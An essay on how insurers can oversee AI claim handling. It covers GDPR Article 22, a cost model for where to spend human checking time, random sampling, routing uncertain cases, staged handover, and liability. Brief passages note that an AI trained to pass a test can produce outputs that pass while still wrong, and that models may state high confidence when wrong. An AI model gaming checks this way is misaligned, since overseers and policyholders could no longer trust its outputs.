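Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives policyholders some protection. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

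Refusing a large claim would probably count as a significant decision, and a quick signature from a reviewer wouldn't be enough. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each refusal, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did in the United States, would be unlikely to meet that standard.

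Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped this change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed a common position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* notes that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, so the existing text remains in force for now.

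In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that most rely, without evidence, on people's ability to provide meaningful review. People often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and they sometimes overrule it when it is right. Green argued that such policies can do harm, because a nominal human reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets its owners blame someone else. He proposed requiring government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

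This standard is demanding, and small agencies have few people who could run the experiments. The evidence Green reviewed also predates ChatGPT. Removing the requirement for a reviewer could also leave some people with nobody to appeal to. But an employer can apply the central idea with little effort. Before relying on a reviewer's checks as a safeguard, it can mix 20 past cases with known errors into the reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer catches.

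### Loss prevented per minute

Where the law leaves the choice open, an employer can compare tasks by the loss that a minute of checking would prevent:

value per minute = p × L × d / m,

where p is AI's error rate, L is the average loss from an error, d is the share of errors that a check catches, and m is the number of minutes a check takes. The table applies this to an invented week in a claims office. Fraud screening here means that AI decides which claims look suspicious.

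| Task | Outputs | Error rate | Loss per error | Share caught | Minutes per check | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 2,000 | 1% | $20 | 90% | 1 | $0.18 |
| Letters | 500 | 3% | $50 | 80% | 3 | $0.40 |
| Claim decisions | 300 | 2% | $1,500 | 60% | 10 | $1.80 |
| Fraud screening | 300 | 0.5% | $8,000 | 30% | 20 | $0.60 |

The expected loss on a claim decision is 2 per cent of $1,500, or $30. A ten-minute check catches 60 per cent of errors, so it prevents $18 of loss on average.

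Checking everything would take 12,500 minutes, and the office has 1,200. If it checks 9.6 per cent of each task, it prevents about $956 of loss. If it spends all its time on claim decisions, it can check 120 of them and prevent $2,160 of loss, more than twice as much.

No single column of the table would have given this answer reliably. Letters have the highest error rate, and data entry is the easiest to check. Fraud screening has the highest expected losses, at $12,000 a week compared with $9,000 for claim decisions. But a fraud screening check takes twice as long as a claim check and catches half as large a share of the errors.

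On these figures, 1,200 minutes of checking is too little. At median wages, a minute of an adjuster's time costs about 62 cents and a minute of a clerk's about 39 cents. Another minute on claim decisions prevents $1.80 of loss, so the insurer should pay for more checking until someone reviews all 300, which would take 3,000 minutes. After that, further checking would roughly break even on fraud screening and letters and lose money on data entry. Wages leave out overheads, so the case for checking letters is slightly weaker than this.

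The rule also applies within a task. All else being equal, checking a $15,000 claim is worth ten times as much as checking a $1,500 one, so the office should start with the largest claims.

This method's main weakness is that it relies on averages. A typical bad letter may cost $50, but one that reveals a policyholder's illness to a neighbour could do harm that the average doesn't reflect. The share of errors an examiner catches can also change during the day. If a tired examiner catches only 20 per cent of wrong claim decisions by late afternoon, another minute on claims is worth 60 cents, no more than a minute on fraud screening. The office might then do better to give the examiner a different task or let them stop for the day.

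### Why some minutes should go to random samples

If the office spent every minute checking claim decisions, it would have no information about its other tasks. Suppose it instead keeps a fifth of its time, 240 minutes, to check the same fraction of each of the four tasks, choosing items at random. That is enough to check about 38 database entries, ten letters, six claim decisions and six fraud screenings a week. The other 960 minutes go to 96 more claim decisions. This plan prevents about $1,919 of loss, $241 less than checking claims alone.

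For the $241, the office gets a warning when the table goes out of date. Suppose a new template raises the error rate in letters from 3 to 20 per cent. The extra errors would cost $4,250 a week, and a minute spent checking letters would be worth $2.67, more than a minute spent on claims. An office that checks only claims would keep doing so until enough policyholders complained.

Checking ten letters a week is enough to notice a change that large. The checker would find two or more errors in a week's sample about once in 44 weeks at the old error rate, and about every other week at the new one. A year of sampling costs about $12,500 in losses that the office could otherwise have prevented, so it pays for itself if it reveals one such fault three weeks sooner than complaints would and someone then fixes it.

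The sample has to be random. Checking only the letters that look odd may find more errors, but it won't show how common errors are among those that look fine.

Checking a small sample is unlikely to catch rare errors that are hard to see. If the checker reviews six fraud screenings a week and catches 30 per cent of the errors in them, they will find one error about every two years. The office would learn more by giving the AI past claims that investigators have shown to be fraudulent or honest, and counting its mistakes.

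A run of clean samples is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a checker reviews 300 outputs at random and finds no errors. If 1 per cent of outputs contained an error that the checker would notice, the chance of this result would be

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05,

or about one in 20. The office can therefore be fairly confident that noticeable errors occur in less than 1 per cent of outputs. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean samples.

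Dividing the limit on the error rate again, by the share of errors the checker catches, allows for the errors the checker misses. This raises the limit to about 1.2 per cent for letters, 1.7 per cent for claim decisions and 3.3 per cent for fraud screening. Even if 300 checks found no errors, ten of the week's 300 fraud screenings could still be wrong, at a cost of about $80,000.

Collecting the samples takes time too. The plan above would produce 300 checked database entries in about eight weeks, but it would need a year to produce 300 randomly chosen, checked claim decisions. If the AI's developer replaces the model halfway through, half of the evidence will be about a system the office no longer uses.

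### Sending uncertain cases to people

The table treats all 300 claim decisions alike, though the AI's confidence will vary between them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how to use that variation. In their online experiment, people judged whether statements were true or false, and the AI model GPT-4o estimated the probability that each one was true. The researchers measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence and used the results to predict the accuracy of different ways of dividing the work between people and AI. They tested five of these in a second experiment, and all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

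The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's assessment. People who saw a confident assessment did worse than they would have by accepting it. The researchers found that this was mostly because people trusted their own information too much, not because they distrusted the AI. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, as recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did when they had better AI, but the effect was too small to justify hiding the assessment.

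Showing people AI's assessment of the uncertain cases added almost nothing. The benefit came from dividing the work between AI and people rather than having both work on the same case. This is consistent with earlier experiments. Margondai and colleagues conclude that people and AI together often do worse than the stronger of the two alone, though the largest review they cite, of 106 experiments, mostly covers systems older than today's language models.

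Some employers may want or need a person to make every decision. In that situation, the researchers found that people did significantly better with the AI's assessment than without it. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as an exact probability.

Suppose AI is 95 per cent sure of its decisions on 60 claims and 60 per cent sure on another 40, and is right as often as those figures imply. A human examiner gets 80 per cent of claims of either kind right. AI alone would decide 81 of the 100 claims correctly, and the examiner alone would decide 80 correctly. If the examiner takes the 40 uncertain claims and AI decides the rest, the total rises to 89.

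Now suppose a better AI is 98 per cent sure of 90 claims and 75 per cent sure of ten. Alone it gets about 95.7 right, and dividing the work with people adds only half a claim. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated a similarly small gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy would send people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements, and would be barely more accurate than leaving everything to AI. As AI improves, average accuracy becomes a weaker reason for routine human checking, and the case for it depends more on high stakes and confident AI errors.

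Those confident errors are the main risk of copying this policy in an office. The policy works only if AI is right about 95 per cent of the time when it states 95 per cent confidence. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which language models mostly stated confidence of 80 to 100 per cent, whether or not they were right. Newer models may do better, but an employer should test this by including confident cases in its random sample and comparing the stated confidence with how often the AI was right.

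The experiment also counted every mistake equally, but claims differ in value. If AI is 97 per cent sure about a $50,000 claim, the expected loss from accepting its decision is up to $1,500. If it is only 70 per cent sure about a $500 claim, the expected loss is up to $150. The examiner should therefore check the larger claim, even though AI is far more confident about it. Applying the allocation rule to individual claims means replacing the average error rate with one minus AI's confidence in each claim.

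In the EU, an insurer would also have to consider Article 22 of the GDPR before letting AI refuse claims on its own. The insurer could let the AI approve claims when its confidence is high and send every proposed refusal to an examiner. That protects policyholders, but overpaid claimants seldom complain, so the insurer would still have to include some approvals in the random sample.

### Letting software do the simple checks

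Software can do checks that need no judgement, such as confirming that the date of loss falls within the policy period, that the payment matches the approved amount, or that an entry matches the typed form it came from. If such a test caught 80 per cent of data-entry errors, it would prevent $320 of loss a week, which is more than the random sample costs.

If the test wrongly flags 2 per cent of the correct entries, the office has about 40 false alarms and 16 real errors to sort out. At a minute each, that takes nearly an hour of human time. An examiner who spent that time on claims instead would prevent about $100 of loss. The test is still worth having, but a version that flagged 10 per cent of correct entries would cost more than it saved.

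A more serious objection is that outputs can pass a test and still be wrong. For example, a refusal letter can have every required part but cite an exclusion that doesn't apply. The risk is greater if a developer has trained the AI to pass the same test. A second AI may help by reading the letter, but it can miss the same errors. The office should therefore keep including letters that pass the test in its random sample.

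### Handing over in stages

An employer can also limit how much it delegates until it has evidence of how well AI does the work. An insurer might first have AI and examiners decide the same claims, without showing the examiners AI's answers, and compare the results. Next, AI would make each decision and an examiner would approve it. Later, AI might settle small claims alone while examiners check a sample. The insurer would write down in advance what results AI must achieve to move to the next stage, and what would return it to an earlier one.

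The speed of the handover then depends on the time available for checking. With 1,200 minutes a week, examiners can approve 120 AI decisions, so the insurer should give AI no more than 120 of the 300 claims at that stage. If AI can move on only after 300 decisions in a row in which examiners find no errors, the stage will last at least two and a half weeks. An AI with the 2 per cent error rate in the table would pass this test only about one time in 37, even though examiners miss 40 per cent of its errors. Even an AI with a 0.1 per cent error rate would fail about one time in six. An easier test would let through more good systems, but also more bad ones.

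The strongest argument against this approach is the delay. A rival that hands over everything at once saves money sooner, and if its AI turns out to be reliable, the cautious insurer has paid for examiners it didn't need. Passing a stage is also weaker evidence of reliability when errors take months to surface, because examiners may approve a wrong refusal that only a court would later overturn. In principle, the AI should also return to an earlier stage after every significant change, but managers will be reluctant to do this several times a year.

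Taking work back from AI requires people who can still do it. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots practice flying without autopilot, and suggests that oversight rules should require people to show that they can override a system. Both ideas are sensible, but the article is an opinion piece and reports no trial of either. An insurer could apply the first by having examiners decide a small, random share of claims without AI. This would preserve some of their skill and let the insurer keep comparing their decisions with the AI's.

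### Making someone answer for the loss

Software tests and staged handovers work only if an employer wants to find errors. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, can create that motive. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to skip checks when others bear the damage, so they want liability rules that make firms pay for rare but severe losses. They also expect companies to start selling "liability-as-a-service", in which a supplier guarantees the results of AI's work and pays when they are wrong.

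The claims office's priorities for checking depend on whose losses it counts. Its table assumes that the insurer bears the full $1,500 loss when AI makes a wrong decision. Suppose instead that every error is a wrongful refusal, and that policyholders bear the loss unless they appeal and win, which only 5 per cent do. The insurer's expected loss per error falls to $75, and a minute spent checking claims is worth 9 cents to it. Claim decisions drop from first priority to last, below data entry. An insurer that followed the allocation rule but counted only its own losses would move every checker off the task where policyholders stand to lose most.

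Larger awards could correct this. If one in 20 wrongly refused policyholders succeeds, each successful one would have to receive $30,000 for the insurer to pay the full $1,500 per error on average. Unlike a rule requiring a human reviewer, larger awards would let the insurer choose the cheapest way to prevent errors, whether through better software, more examiners or less AI.

In practice, many courts would consider awards of 20 times the loss unfair, and such awards would attract weak claims. The policyholder also has to discover the error and prove it, which is hard when the insurer holds the records. A small company may go out of business before it pays, and a careful one may give up an AI system that would have made fewer mistakes than its staff. Insurance against AI errors could help when a small company can't pay, and an underwriter could require evidence of checking before offering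 cover. But underwriters have few past losses to base prices on, and a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from many customers at once.

Liability also works slowly, and an employer can't set its own liability. But any insurer can fill in the table using the policyholder's loss instead of the insurer's.
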